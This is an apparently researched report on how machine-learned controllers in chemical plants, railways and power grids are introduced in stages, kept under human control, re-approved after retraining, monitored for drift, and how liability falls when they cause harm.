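| Direct control, 17 January to 21 February 2022 | Set both valves, within rule-based limits | Continuous running and saleable product | The operator stops the AI; interlocks stay active |
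| Extended test, until March 2023 | Set both valves | Stability in all seasons, lower steam use | As above |
| Routine use | Set both valves | No planned end | As above |

Unlike shadow mode, hand entry tests how the controller deals with the results of its own settings, because an operator types them into the plant's control system and the column responds. But the operator removes the worst proposals before they take effect, so the step shows little about how the controller would recover from them. Engineers sent the model back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear.

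Most of the published checks are questions with no stated passing threshold. People outside the two companies therefore cannot tell how many rejected proposals would have been too many, or how satisfied the veteran operators had to be.

#### The operators' telephone calls

During the 35 days (840 hours) of direct control, several operators called a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the AI. Staff recalled in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that the operators were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. ENEOS Materials reports that nobody took over manually in that period, so the operators presumably left the AI running.

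The calls show that operators were watching closely, but also suggest that some were unsure of their authority. An operator who phones a colleague before stopping a controller loses minutes and may be talked out of a sound decision. A company can avoid this by stating before the step begins that any operator may stop the controller without asking, and that nobody will have to justify a stop that later proves unnecessary.

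#### What the fallback was

Staff said they could simply stop the AI and return to the distributed control system, the ordinary computer system that runs the plant. But that system had never managed these two valves automatically, so operators would go back to adjusting the valves themselves every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day.

Manual control was a strong fallback in 2022 because every operator on the team had recent practice, but it weakens the longer the controller runs. By 2026 the controller had been running for more than four years, and an operator who joined during that time may hardly have worked the valves by hand. Regular shifts under manual control would maintain the skill but use some extra steam.

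#### The results, and who reported them

After a planned maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for most of another year. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March that ENEOS Materials had agreed to adopt it officially. The controller had kept the liquid level stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year, and had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. That figure is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use.

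Yokogawa has given conflicting accounts of which model produced this record. According to its 2023 announcement, the same control model remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. According to a later customer story, a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the later account is right, the 35-day test and the year-long test covered different models, and their hours should not be added together.

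Even four years on one model without a dangerous failure, about 35,000 hours, would fall well short of demonstrating SIL 1. Under the 3/T rule, that record would give an upper bound of roughly one failure in 11,700 hours, while SIL 1 requires no more than one in 100,000. One of the plant's staff nevertheless put the current model's reliability at 100%. ENEOS Materials kept the alarms and interlocks in place throughout, so it did not rely on that figure for safety.

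### Kawasaki: more valves, fewer published steps

ENEOS, the oil company that bought JSR's rubber business, has a separate project at its Kawasaki refinery with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Their system uses past plant data, supplemented by simulation, to predict future sensor readings and the valve movements needed.

| When | Unit | Factors monitored | Valves adjusted | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
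| 2021 | Butadiene extraction | 25 | 12 | Two days |
| From January 2023 | Butadiene extraction | 13 | 9 | Continuous |
| From January 2024 | Crude oil distillation | 24 | 13 | Continuous |

The figures for the two-day trial come from Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). Those for the later butadiene work come from ENEOS (2023) and cover repeated tests of a system that used 363 sensors for its predictions. By these figures, the system controlled fewer valves in the later tests than in the trial. The companies do not explain the difference, but they may have counted differently or found a smaller set of valves easier to control well.

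The crude oil unit, where a refinery first separates crude oil into products, was a bigger step. It has 930 sensors to monitor, and switching to a different crude disturbs the whole unit. ENEOS (2024) reported that the system kept the unit stable during a switch and was more stable and efficient than manual operation, but gave no percentage. According to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, both units are now in regular operation.

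The controller at Kawasaki runs a larger and more complicated process than the one at Yokkaichi, but the steps in its introduction are harder to follow. ENEOS and Preferred Networks describe a short trial, repeated tests and continuous running, but they do not report a period of hand entry, the criteria for moving from one step to the next, or how often operators took over. A company that wanted to copy one of the two projects would learn more from Yokkaichi.

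### What the Japanese authorities looked at

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (March 2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, shows how seven AI projects, including these two, applied the ministries' guidelines. At that time, neither controller had completed a reported trial of direct control.

The Kawasaki system already acted on the plant, with its output "directly reflected in plant operation". Its developers set two safety goals for it: keeping its commands within the range of safe operation, and recognising when the plant had moved outside the conditions the system was trained on. A controller that reports unfamiliar conditions gives operators a reason to take back control before anything has gone wrong. ENEOS has not reported how reliably the system recognises such conditions.

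The Yokkaichi system was at first a "reference system", and people decided whether to use its values. Ten months later it was setting the valves itself. Under the guidelines' table of harm and human involvement, that change can require a full SIL assessment instead of level 0.2, unless independent protection rules out the harm. A company therefore has to repeat the classification whenever it moves the system to a new stage of autonomy. The 2021 entry for Yokkaichi covers only its use as a reference system.

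The council's case file is a set of worked examples and records no decision to approve either controller. Japan's economy ministry, one of the three bodies behind the guidelines, subsidised both projects. The companies mentioned no regulator's approval of direct control in their announcements, which is normal for process plants.

Yokogawa's project leader and JSR's head of production engineering had served together on the committee that drafted the guidelines. They were well placed to apply them properly, but nobody independent has published a check on whether they did. The performance figures for both plants come from the companies that built or bought the systems.

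### Revenue service demonstration on US railways

The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) runs a more formal test sequence for positive train control (PTC), which automatically brakes a train to prevent collisions, derailments from excess speed, movements through wrongly set switches, and entry into work zones. PTC is conventional software that provides independent protection, but its test sequence is useful here because it takes a train-stopping system from the laboratory into ordinary traffic.

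The Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC Testing* (2018), a set of discussion slides that does not represent official policy, describes the sequence. The underlying regulation is binding and requires a railroad to get FRA's written approval before it field-tests an uncertified PTC system on the general rail network.

Laboratory testing comes first, without FRA's participation. Engineers test each part, then all of them together, and must fix any serious defects before moving on. For field testing, FRA approves the test plan and may send staff to watch. A typical condition is that tests involving automatic braking must not use trains in revenue service, which carry paying passengers or freight.

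The last stage before certification is the revenue service demonstration. Ordinary trains run with the system switched on, under conditions that FRA sets. Before it starts, the railroad typically has to:

- complete a set number of consecutive end-to-end runs without an anomaly or failure
- close every serious software issue and list the remaining ones
- train the staff involved
- agree with FRA on how it will collect and report data

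During the demonstration, the railroad must complete a minimum number of consecutive runs without a "critical anomaly". Critical anomalies include failing to brake when necessary, braking without warning and braking unnecessarily, so a system cannot pass by stopping trains in every uncertain situation. The railroad reports critical anomalies to FRA immediately and sends a monthly summary that includes how often crews cut the system out. The stage ends when FRA approves the railroad's safety plan and certifies the system.

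A company testing a learned controller could use most of this. The count of consecutive clean runs is especially practical, because one bad run resets it to zero and nobody has to argue over whether the average is good enough. A system with a 1% chance of an anomaly in each run has about a 37% chance of completing 100 clean runs in a row at the first attempt. If the chance of an anomaly is 0.1%, that rises to about 90%.

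### The Parallel Systems pilot

FRA has also approved a staged test of freight vehicles without a driver on board. Parallel Systems, an American start-up, builds battery-powered rail vehicles that work in pairs, with one shipping container resting on both. Two small railroads in Georgia asked in August 2023 to test them on 160 miles of track. FRA's documents describe sensors, radios and computers but do not mention machine learning, so the pilot is evidence of how FRA stages tests but not of how it treats learned controllers.

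The approval has seven phases, which the Federal Railroad Administration's *Program Approval* (2025) sets out:

| Phase | What is new | What the railroads must validate before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic communications, traction and braking | Vehicle controls, test procedures and safety protocols |
| 2 | Longer distances and more varied territory | Controls over that territory; electrical detection of the vehicle at a crossing |
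| 3 | Remote operation with direct supervision | Remote monitoring and video, including backup when communications fail |
| 4 | Extended remote operation | Final checks of controls, monitoring and detection |
| 5 | Upgrades to the vehicle | All of these again, on the upgraded vehicle |
| 6 | Running alongside conventional trains | Reliable controls and safe mixed operation |
| 7 | Several vehicles in a group over the whole route | Group operation, which completes the programme |

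Phase 5 is unusual and sensible because it is reserved for the changes engineers nearly always want to make after a system's first trials. It includes new tests before the vehicle runs among other trains.

After each phase, a panel from the railroads, Parallel Systems and FRA reviews the results, and the next phase can begin only with FRA's written approval. Before phase 3, the railroads must also submit updated safety plans and get them approved. FRA can change or rescind the whole approval based on the test results.

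During a test, people can take back control with an electronic emergency stop on every control console or a manual cut-off switch on each vehicle. A vehicle also brakes automatically if it loses communication for longer than a documented time. People flag road traffic at every crossing in every phase.

#### What FRA reviewed

This review was much closer than any on record for the Japanese controllers. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) described it in a decision letter of 15 January. Six working groups covered track, mechanical equipment, signalling, crossings, operating practices and control systems. FRA's Railroad Safety Board attended a demonstration, held a public hearing, and considered 155 public comments, of which 122 raised concerns.

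Some commenters worried about road crossings. FRA shared the concern and changed the conditions to require flagging at all of them. Others asked for certified crews. FRA replied that nobody could yet qualify on equipment its regulations did not cover, and pointed to the programme's extra "vehicle supervisor", who can trigger an emergency stop.

FRA also had to suspend existing rules to allow the test. Many of these concerned parts that the vehicle lacks, such as a cab. FRA suspended the ban on tampering with safety devices because the tests required it and other precautions were in place. A test stage can remove some ordinary protections, and the conditions have to make up for them. The approval covers only testing, not commercial service.

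Worrell reported in *Parallel Systems First Commercial Pilot* that the vehicle had finished phase 1 by September 2025. It had covered 90 miles on a two-mile section and, according to the company, passed every safety milestone. Phase 2 then began on 30 miles of track with 43 road crossings. FreightWaves' *Autonomous rail intermodal cars to begin testing this month* had earlier described the plan to disconnect the two-mile section for the phase 1 tests.

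Another American company, Intramotev, has staged its work by starting on track that federal rail rules do not cover. It ran self-propelled rail cars on closed loops at mines and industrial plants. In November 2026, Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars* reported plans to use them on a city-owned railroad in Columbia, Missouri. Running the cars on a closed loop can test their motors and brakes, but the loop has few of the road crossings and other trains found on a public line.

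### Permits that expire: new power stations in Europe

European grid rules have a staged process that does not depend on how a generator's controls work. Under Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631, which is binding, the largest new power stations need three notifications from the grid company they connect to:

- An **energisation notification** lets the owner power up the station's internal network and auxiliary equipment from the grid. The two sides must first agree on protection and control settings.
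- An **interim notification** lets the station generate for a limited time. The owner must supply technical data, simulation models and studies of how the station should behave, and then carry out compliance tests.
- A **final notification** lets it operate indefinitely, once the owner has resolved every mismatch with the requirements.

The interim notification lasts at most 24 months. The grid company can extend it only if the owner has made substantial progress towards full compliance. If a station with a final notification later loses a required capability, it operates under a limited notification, normally for up to 12 months.

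A power station loses its permission to generate if its owner doesn't complete the tests within a time limit. The limit is useful because the owner has to produce evidence to keep the station generating. At Yokkaichi, the companies could have kept the controller in its extended test for as long as they liked. No equivalent to the power station scheme exists for a learned controller in a grid company's own control room.

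### Britain's 2026 plan

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, has not set formal stages for AI. Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), published on 29 May at the government's request, contains six actions and no new requirements. The regulator intends to apply existing safety law to AI rather than write rules specific to it.

Two of the actions concern guidance for companies. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Office of Rail and Road set a deadline of the end of September 2026 for a digital safety strategy, in which it plans to clarify safety risks and expectations for AI. Updated guidance on how Britain's rail safety regulations and its common method for assessing risk apply to AI was due by the end of December. A review of the regulations had found that few people in the industry knew about the help already available.

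A third action, on authorising trains and infrastructure, looks at whether the regulator, assessors and applicants could use AI to prepare and evaluate evidence. A company that wants to put a machine-learned signal reader on a train will find little in it about the evidence needed for the signal reader itself.

The part of the plan closest to staged autonomy is a report, due by the end of March 2027, on new ways of regulating. These might include "sandboxes", in which companies test a new approach for a limited time with safeguards and oversight. The regulator also mentions informal trials and earlier discussions with applicants. It expects to learn from industry projects on maintaining infrastructure, producing timetables and running the network. All of this is exploratory, and the plan does not specify who could end a trial or on what evidence.

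### Grades of automation

Railways already have a familiar scale that looks like a ladder of autonomy. International standards for urban railways define grades of automation, usually shortened to GoA:

- **GoA 1:** a driver drives, and automatic protection supervises.
- **GoA 2:** the system drives between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track and handles problems.
- **GoA 3:** nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant on board can deal with doors and emergencies.
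- **GoA 4:** the train runs without staff on board.

The grades describe which tasks people do, but they don't specify how reliable the system must be at the others or what proof a company needs. Line 14 of the Paris Metro has run at GoA 4 since 1998 with conventional software in a closed tunnel, where platform doors keep people off the track. A driverless regional train that relies on a learned detector to spot people on an open line would have the same grade, but its safety case would be far harder to make.

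Experience at one grade also does not count as evidence for the next. A railway that has operated at GoA 2 for ten years without an accident would know a great deal about how well the system accelerates and brakes. But it would have almost no evidence of how well a machine watches the track, because the driver did that the whole time, and moving to GoA 4 would hand the driver's tasks to the machine.

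The grades are still a good checklist. A company planning to move up a grade can list every task the driver or attendant will give up, including informal ones, and decide what evidence each requires.

### Do stages create momentum?

Critics of staged approval can argue that the earlier steps effectively settle the final decision before anyone formally makes it. After each step, the company has spent more money, retrained its staff and announced its success. The next step looks small compared with the last, and people start asking for reasons to stop rather than reasons to continue.

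The cases here give this some support. By April 2025, Parallel Systems had raised about $100 million and had a backlog of more than 300 vehicles. It expected to start commercial operations by 2026, although in September 2025 five of the seven test phases remained and FRA had not approved any commercial service. FRA also set aside many public comments, from both supporters and opponents, because they concerned regular operation and not the tests. It said the comments would matter if the railroads applied to go beyond the tests, but by then the investors and the railroads will have much more to lose from a refusal.

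Legislation can add to the pressure. Congress let railroads that had not finished installing PTC apply for a later schedule. Among other conditions, the largest freight railroads and Amtrak had to have installed PTC, or at least started revenue service demonstration, on most of the lines that needed it, according to the statute's text on govinfo. This gave railroads a reason to begin the demonstration by a certain date even if another month of field testing would have been wise. The U.S. Department of Transportation specified that only a demonstration approved by FRA would count, so railroads still had to pass a technical check. Delay also carried a risk, since trains without PTC lacked its protection.

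Asking for permission once, after the complete system is built, also creates pressure to approve it. The company has already spent nearly all of the project's money, and the regulator has less evidence on which to refuse than it would have after a staged trial.

Three arrangements make it easier to stop. The company or regulator can set the criteria for failure before the step begins. Someone who does not gain from success can decide whether to continue, as FRA does between phases of the Parallel pilot. And permission can expire, as it does for new power stations. Yokkaichi published none of these arrangements, and its world-first announcements and company award would have made a withdrawal embarrassing. But stopping the AI there was easy, since it only meant using more steam and more of the operators' time.

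European rail law has a rule on adding up recent small changes, which partly addresses the problem of a long series of small steps. Applied to staged autonomy, the rule means comparing the new step with the railway as it was before the first step, as well as with the most recent arrangement.

### Quiet early stages and rare events

A step that ends without incident can be weak evidence of safety. A controller that failed dangerously once every 1,000 hours on average would have a 43% chance of running for 840 hours without such a failure. By the same reasoning as for hours, the 90 miles in phase 1 of the Parallel pilot would support a bound of only one failure in 30 miles.

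One reply is that early steps limit the harm while engineers look for common faults. If a vehicle fails to brake on two miles of disconnected track, it damages itself and perhaps some equipment. The same fault in phase 6 could cause a collision. The short test does not have to prove that the brakes will almost never fail, as long as nobody later treats it as proof.

Engineers can also create rare conditions on purpose. FRA requires the railroads to show that the backup works when communications fail, which they can do without waiting for a real failure. A plant could disconnect a sensor or change the feed while experienced operators stand by. Such tests cover only the events that somebody has thought of, but that is still more than would occur in a month of uneventful operation.

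Small deviations give earlier warning than accidents do. The Yokkaichi controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff hope to reduce that to about 2%. If the level started to leave the band once a week instead of once a month, engineers would have a reason to withdraw the controller long before an interlock tripped. Tracking deviations gives warning of gradual trouble, but not of a model that performs perfectly until it receives an unfamiliar input.

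At Yokkaichi the interlocks stayed in place through every step, so the company never had to claim that the controller would almost never fail.

A learned obstacle detector on a train is different because the driver provides the protection during the trials, and the last step removes the driver. The company therefore needs its evidence about the model before that step begins.

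## Keeping approval when the controller or its surroundings change

The tests behind an approval cover one set of parameters, used for one purpose in one setting. If the company retrains the controller or moves it to another line, the company can no longer rely on all of those results. European rail law applies the same principle across borders. Under the European Commission's Regulation 402/2013, an assessor must respect an earlier assessor's report on the same system only if the applicant shows that the system will work under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions as before.

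Conventional software also needs new tests after a change, but engineers can often trace which functions a changed line of code affects. Retraining can alter every parameter at once, and a retrained model that makes fewer errors overall can still make new ones. Suppose a signal reader misreads 20 of 10,000 test images and a retrained version misreads 12. Seven of those 12 may be images that the old version read correctly. If one of them is a red signal read as clear, the railway has a hazard it did not have before.

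### A new model, new surroundings or a new use

Retraining is the easiest change to notice because someone decides to do it. A change in the surroundings, such as a new type of signal gantry, can make a model unreliable even if its parameters stay the same. EPSF considered an accuracy level guaranteed only while the training data remain valid, and wanted applicants to describe how they would ensure the data stayed valid.

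New gantries also involve two companies, since the track manager installs them and a train operator runs the camera. The track manager must assess its own change, but it will miss this problem unless it knows that some trains read its signals by camera.

Sensors can become less accurate with age, so a controller's inputs can change without anyone deciding to change them. If a temperature sensor on a distillation column starts to read 2°C low, a conventional controller will run the column 2°C too hot, which an engineer can work out in advance. A learned controller that takes in 40 readings may then receive a combination that appears nowhere in its training data, and nobody can calculate its response by hand.

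A plant that deliberately changes its feedstock should review the change even if the controller stays the same, because OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* list new raw materials as a possible change in process technology.

The use can change while the model and its surroundings stay the same, as when a company lets a controller that only gave advice start to act. Settings matter too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a recruitment tool whose user lowers the shortlisting cut-off through the supplier's own menu. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. Raising the threshold at which a plant's fault detector gives an alert is a similar change.

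### Frozen learning and event recording

EPSF wanted models to stop learning when they enter service so that investigators can replay an accident, but it left open whether freezing a model is necessary and sufficient for this. It is not strictly necessary, because a company could save a copy of the parameters after every update. A stronger reason to freeze the model is that updates would make it differ from the one engineers tested. Freezing is not sufficient either, because the same parameters can give slightly different results on another processor or with another software library, so the company also has to record which ones the model used.

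For the inputs, EPSF pointed to the juridical recording unit, the train's equivalent of a flight recorder. Camera images need far more storage than speeds and brake commands. An uncompressed high-definition camera produces:

1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 bytes × 25 images per second ≈ 156 megabytes per second

The uncompressed images take up about 560 gigabytes an hour. Compression shrinks the recording but discards detail, so a replay might not reproduce the error. One solution is to compress the images before they reach the model, so that the model and the recorder receive identical data. A plant produces far less data. At 40 sensor readings a second and 8 bytes each, a year of readings takes up about 10 gigabytes, and the company can keep them all.

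After a controller is frozen, engineers can still train a new version away from the railway, test it, freeze it and install it. The company has to determine what approval the new version needs.

### What the change rules require of a retrained model

#### European railways

Under Regulation 402/2013, the company judges whether retraining a model is a significant change. Two of the six criteria make that judgement less likely, because the company can usually reload the old parameters and machine learning is less of a novelty the second time. The worst credible consequence makes it more likely, unless a barrier outside the system, such as train protection, would prevent the accident. The company also has to judge each small retraining together with the others made since its last full risk assessment.

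If the retraining is significant, the company has to repeat the full risk assessment and then sign a declaration that it controls all identified hazards to an acceptable level. Some significant changes also need a new authorisation.

The authority cannot demand further checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk, which is difficult when nobody can interpret the model's parameters. The company's annual safety report summarizes its decisions about which changes were significant, but by the time the authority sees it, the retrained model may have been running for months.

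#### American process plants

OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* binds plants that hold specified quantities of dangerous substances. It requires a written procedure for every change except a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. The case for treating a retrained model as a replacement in kind is weak, even if the specification only says that the controller must hold the column at temperature. The non-binding guidelines list "computer program revisions" among changes to equipment, and two models that meet the same temperature target may react very differently when the cooling fails.

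Before making a change, the company must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The company must also train the affected staff. A separate safety review before start-up is compulsory only if the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, such as its safe pressure limits, so retraining the controller alone might not trigger one.

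The guidelines also call for operating instructions that describe the logic of the control software, but the company can describe at most a learned controller's inputs, limits and behavior in tests.

#### The North American grid

NERC's 2024 white paper on real-time operations gives advice on version control and data records, but grid companies don't have to follow it. Good records would let a company establish which model was running during a disturbance and what data it was trained on. A published version history would also have shown which model ran at Yokkaichi after the 2022 shutdown.

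PRC-012-2, the binding standard for remedial action schemes, would usually require a new review after an owner retrains a model. The owner could hardly rely on the exemption for correcting errors, because retraining the model to fix one wrong response can alter its other responses.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will start to apply to electricity supply in December 2027. CERRE explains that a change to such a system is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system as an example of one that may affect compliance.

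Routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind is a borderline case, and the Commission's guidelines on it were still pending in June 2026. How it is treated depends largely on what the first assessment covered. EU guidance on product rules lets a company skip tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This is useful for the recorder and the independent protection, but less so for the model, because retraining may affect the model's behaviour in any situation.

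A grid company that substantially modifies a purchased system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations, so it may prefer to leave retraining to the supplier. The exemption for systems already in service creates a worse incentive, because a company might keep an outdated model running to avoid losing the exemption.

### A column controller retrained after a shutdown

Suppose an American plant has a distillation column that holds enough flammable liquid to come under OSHA's rule. During a four-week shutdown, a crew cleans the column, replaces three temperature sensors and fits a steam valve with 25% more capacity. Engineers then retrain the controller, using past data and an updated simulator.

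The old model is not a safe default, because it was trained on data from a dirty column with a smaller valve, and a setting of 50% now lets in 25% more steam. The conventional code that stops the controller from opening the valve beyond 80% also protects less than it did, since 80% of the new valve's capacity equals 100% of the old one's. To keep the same maximum flow, engineers have to lower the limit to 64%, assuming that flow is proportional to the opening.

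| Earlier evidence | Does it still hold? | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Mostly, if the chemicals and vessels are the same | Redo the parts on overpressure for the larger valve |
| Interlock's logic and failure rate | Yes, because they never depended on the model | Test the interlock after reassembly |
| Expected number of interlock trips | No | Estimate it again, then count trips in service |
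| Code that limits the valve | Yes, but its numbers do not | Lower the upper limit and test it |
| Code that runs the model | Yes, if the computer and libraries are the same | Check the version records |
| Training data | Partly, because old records describe a dirty column | Check coverage of the new conditions |
| Accuracy and stability tests | No | Repeat them and look for new errors |
| Simulated upsets, such as lost cooling | No | Repeat them on the updated simulator |
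| Hours in closed loop | No | Start a new count |
| Staff training | Partly | Explain what has changed and how to stop the controller |

The operators should restart the column by hand, since a start-up after a shutdown has its own procedure and the new model has no track record on the rebuilt column. Once the column is steady, they can spend some weeks entering the model's proposals themselves before it takes over the valve. The company should give that trial an end date. According to OSHA, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if they are not controlled.

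The rule lets the company decide who signs. For a complex change, the guidelines suggest approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Here, the control engineer could sign for the technical basis and test results, maintenance for the valve and sensors, and the safety department for the revised hazard analysis. The operations manager would then authorise the handover. The supplier can provide test records, but the employer has the legal duty to manage the change. The rule does not require OSHA's approval.

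### Approving an update procedure in advance

A company that often retrains its controller could ask for approval of its update procedure instead of each version. The procedure would state what may change, for example the parameters but not the inputs or the limits on the output. It would also specify the training data, the tests and pass marks, who signs off on an update, and how to return to the previous version.

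The main argument for this is speed. The Jiangsu voltage controller's models were updated twice a week, while a review under PRC-012-2 can take four months. A controller updated that often would be about 35 updates behind by the time its first version was approved. Slow approval can also be dangerous. If engineers have fixed a model that misreads signals in low sun, the faulty version stays in service until the review ends.

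The AI Act allows such procedures. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it and the original assessment covered it, and this includes changes that result from a system continuing to learn in service. Outside infrastructure, the US Food and Drug Administration already accepts this approach for medical devices that use machine learning. It can authorise a device with a "predetermined change control plan", and the manufacturer may then release updates that follow the plan without a new application.

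Approving a plan for future versions is open to serious objections, because the reviewer approves tests for versions that do not exist yet, and a bad version can pass by luck. If each unsafe version has an independent 5% chance of passing, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one gets through. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, record the failures and require fresh test data.

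Small losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to raise the rate of missed obstacles by 2% of its previous value, 50 updates can multiply the rate by 2.7. Comparing every version with the one originally approved, as well as with its predecessor, prevents this.

An update can also harm a system that nobody changed. In CERRE's hospital example, a planned update improves a program that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second program uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, and it may perform worse after the update because the scores mean something slightly different. Two columns in series have the same problem if the first one's new controller sends a different mixture to the second. The plan therefore has to include tests of whatever receives the controller's output.

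Approval in advance relies on the tests in the plan to catch bad versions. It suits a valve controller with a reliable interlock behind it, because a bad version that passed the tests would only waste steam or product. It is much less suitable for a driverless train's obstacle detector, because no separate system would catch the detector's errors. Each new version would also have to detect 300 fresh obstacles without a miss to support a claim of even a 1% miss rate.

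### Drift and withdrawal

A frozen model still needs monitoring, because its surroundings keep changing. One method is to compare current inputs with the training data. This can warn the company before any harm occurs, for instance when a camera's images gradually get darker, but it does not show whether the model is making more mistakes. To measure that, the company needs to compare each output with a correct answer. For a model that reads railway signals, the correct answers can come from the signalling system's log.

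Suppose a company's fleet reads 200,000 signals a month and the approved error rate is one in 10,000. The company should expect about 20 errors a month. If it withdraws the model when errors reach 30 in a month, a model that still meets the approved rate will be withdrawn by chance about once every four years. If the true error rate doubles, the company has about a 96% chance of noticing within a month. A lower threshold would detect an increase sooner but cause more needless withdrawals.

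This works only for errors common enough to count. If a dangerous failure happens once in ten million hours, the rate could double without anyone noticing for decades. The company then has to watch for milder signs, such as late braking, commands that a limiter had to correct, or growing disagreement between two sensors.

Withdrawal can start with a lower speed limit or a return to advisory mode before the model is switched off. A railway that no longer employs drivers would have no trains running if it had to suspend every copy of a model after a serious error, so its managers would be under pressure to wait for more evidence. They should agree on the threshold for withdrawal, and on what will run instead, before the model enters service.

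American plants must update their hazard analyses at least every five years. Companies could review learned controllers on a similar schedule, but a controller that engineers retrain monthly would go through 60 versions in five years. Companies should therefore also review it after a set number of updates.

### Reporting incidents

When French railway companies report a safety event to EPSF, they must supply an analysis proportionate to the event's seriousness. American plants have 48 hours to start investigating any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. They must keep the report for five years and share it with the staff whose work it concerns, but OSHA's rule does not require them to send it to other plants.

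Neither system was designed for faults in a shared model. If a limiter blocks a dangerous valve command every week, the plant may have no incident to report, because the protection worked. But another plant may run the same version with a weaker limiter. Plants that use the same model could require one another, through the supplier's contract, to report blocked commands with the version number and recorded inputs. The supplier could then replay each event on the versions its other customers run.

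## Who is liable when a learned controller causes harm

Suppose a learned controller disconnects a healthy substation, and a patient at home is injured when a ventilator stops. Four kinds of responsibility arise, each with its own rules and evidence:

- **The infrastructure company's duty to its regulator.** A regulator or court can punish a breach even if nobody was hurt, and the victims do not receive the fine.
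- **Compensation.** People who suffer harm can claim against the company under a contract or the general law of negligence, where they usually have to prove fault.
- **The supplier's liability for a defective product.** In the EU, the claimant has to prove a defect but not fault.
- **The control-room operator's personal position.** The operator may face discipline or, in serious cases, prosecution.

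### Buying a controller does not transfer the duty

In 2018 an unnamed American utility agreed to pay $2.7 million because a contractor had copied sensitive grid data to its own network, where some of it was open to the internet for 70 days. The contractor broke data rules that the utility had trained it to follow. The Regional Entity for the western grid still attributed one of the two violations to the utility's failure to make sure the contractor complied, according to the penalty notice reproduced in *Exhibit A To Petition for Rulemaking* (Mabee, 2019). The utility neither admitted nor denied the violations.

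The law firm Morgan Lewis concluded in *Data Exposure by Vendor Leads to $2.7 Million NERC Penalty for Utility* that using vendors does not absolve a utility. The case concerned data, but a company that buys a controller is in the same position. Morgan Lewis advised utilities to write contracts that require vendors to reimburse them for breaches the vendors cause. Even with such a contract, the utility keeps its duty.

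The cost moves to the vendor only if the vendor can pay. In August 2020 a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland, killing three people, after heavy rain washed stones out of a drain onto the track. The contractor Carillion had not built the drain to the approved design. Network Rail, which owns the track, had failed to ensure that it did and had never inspected the whole drain, according to the Scottish prosecution service (COPFS, *Rail company sentenced for fatal crash and Fatal Accident Inquiry decision*). The court fined Network Rail £6.7 million. Carillion had ceased trading by then (Railnews, 2023).

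The plant example is the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, which injured 43 people after a safety switch failed and a tank overflowed. The court convicted the site company, Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited, of failing to prevent major accidents. The Independent reported that it also convicted the switch's designer and the firm that installed and maintained the equipment, but under general safety law. The court fined these two suppliers £1,000 each, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences*, and one was already in liquidation.

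A supplier can therefore be liable too, without reducing the company's own liability. In ORR's *Stoneblower prosecution* (2013), a court fined both Network Rail and its maintenance contractor for their parts in the same event.

| Duty | Current maximum fine | Fine in the example |
|---|---|---|
| US grid reliability standards | $1,584,648 per violation per day | $2.7 million |
| British railway safety duties | No upper limit in the higher courts | £6.7 million |
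| British major-hazard site duties | No upper limit in the higher courts | £1.45 million, plus £1 million in costs |

The American figure comes from eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026). It is unchanged from 2025 because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustments (Federal Register, 2026). At American process plants, OSHA can fine an employer up to $165,514 for each wilful or repeated violation.

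Maximum penalties are a poor guide to what companies pay. The regional body counted about 590 days for one of the utility's two violations and 80 for the other. At today's daily maximum, the penalty for those days would be more than $1 billion, almost 400 times the actual penalty.

### What the EU's new product liability law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm caused by defective products. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

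The manufacturer is usually the supplier, but a company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A grid company could therefore face claims as the manufacturer if it trains its own voltage controller, or if it buys a controller and substantially modifies it without the supplier's involvement.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning and its foreseeable effects on connected equipment. If the product is meant to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so.

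The Directive sets no permitted error rate, so it is unclear whether a learned system that errs at a rate the regulator accepted is defective. Suppose a regulator has accepted a train's obstacle detector that misses 1% of obstacles, and the train hits a person the detector missed. The supplier can argue that the public is entitled to expect only the approved performance. The victim can reply that anyone is entitled to expect a detector to see a person standing on the track. Approval alone does not settle the dispute, because the supplier escapes liability only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect.

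Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. With a learned controller, this could require expert analysis of a model that only the supplier holds, so the Directive helps claimants prove their case.

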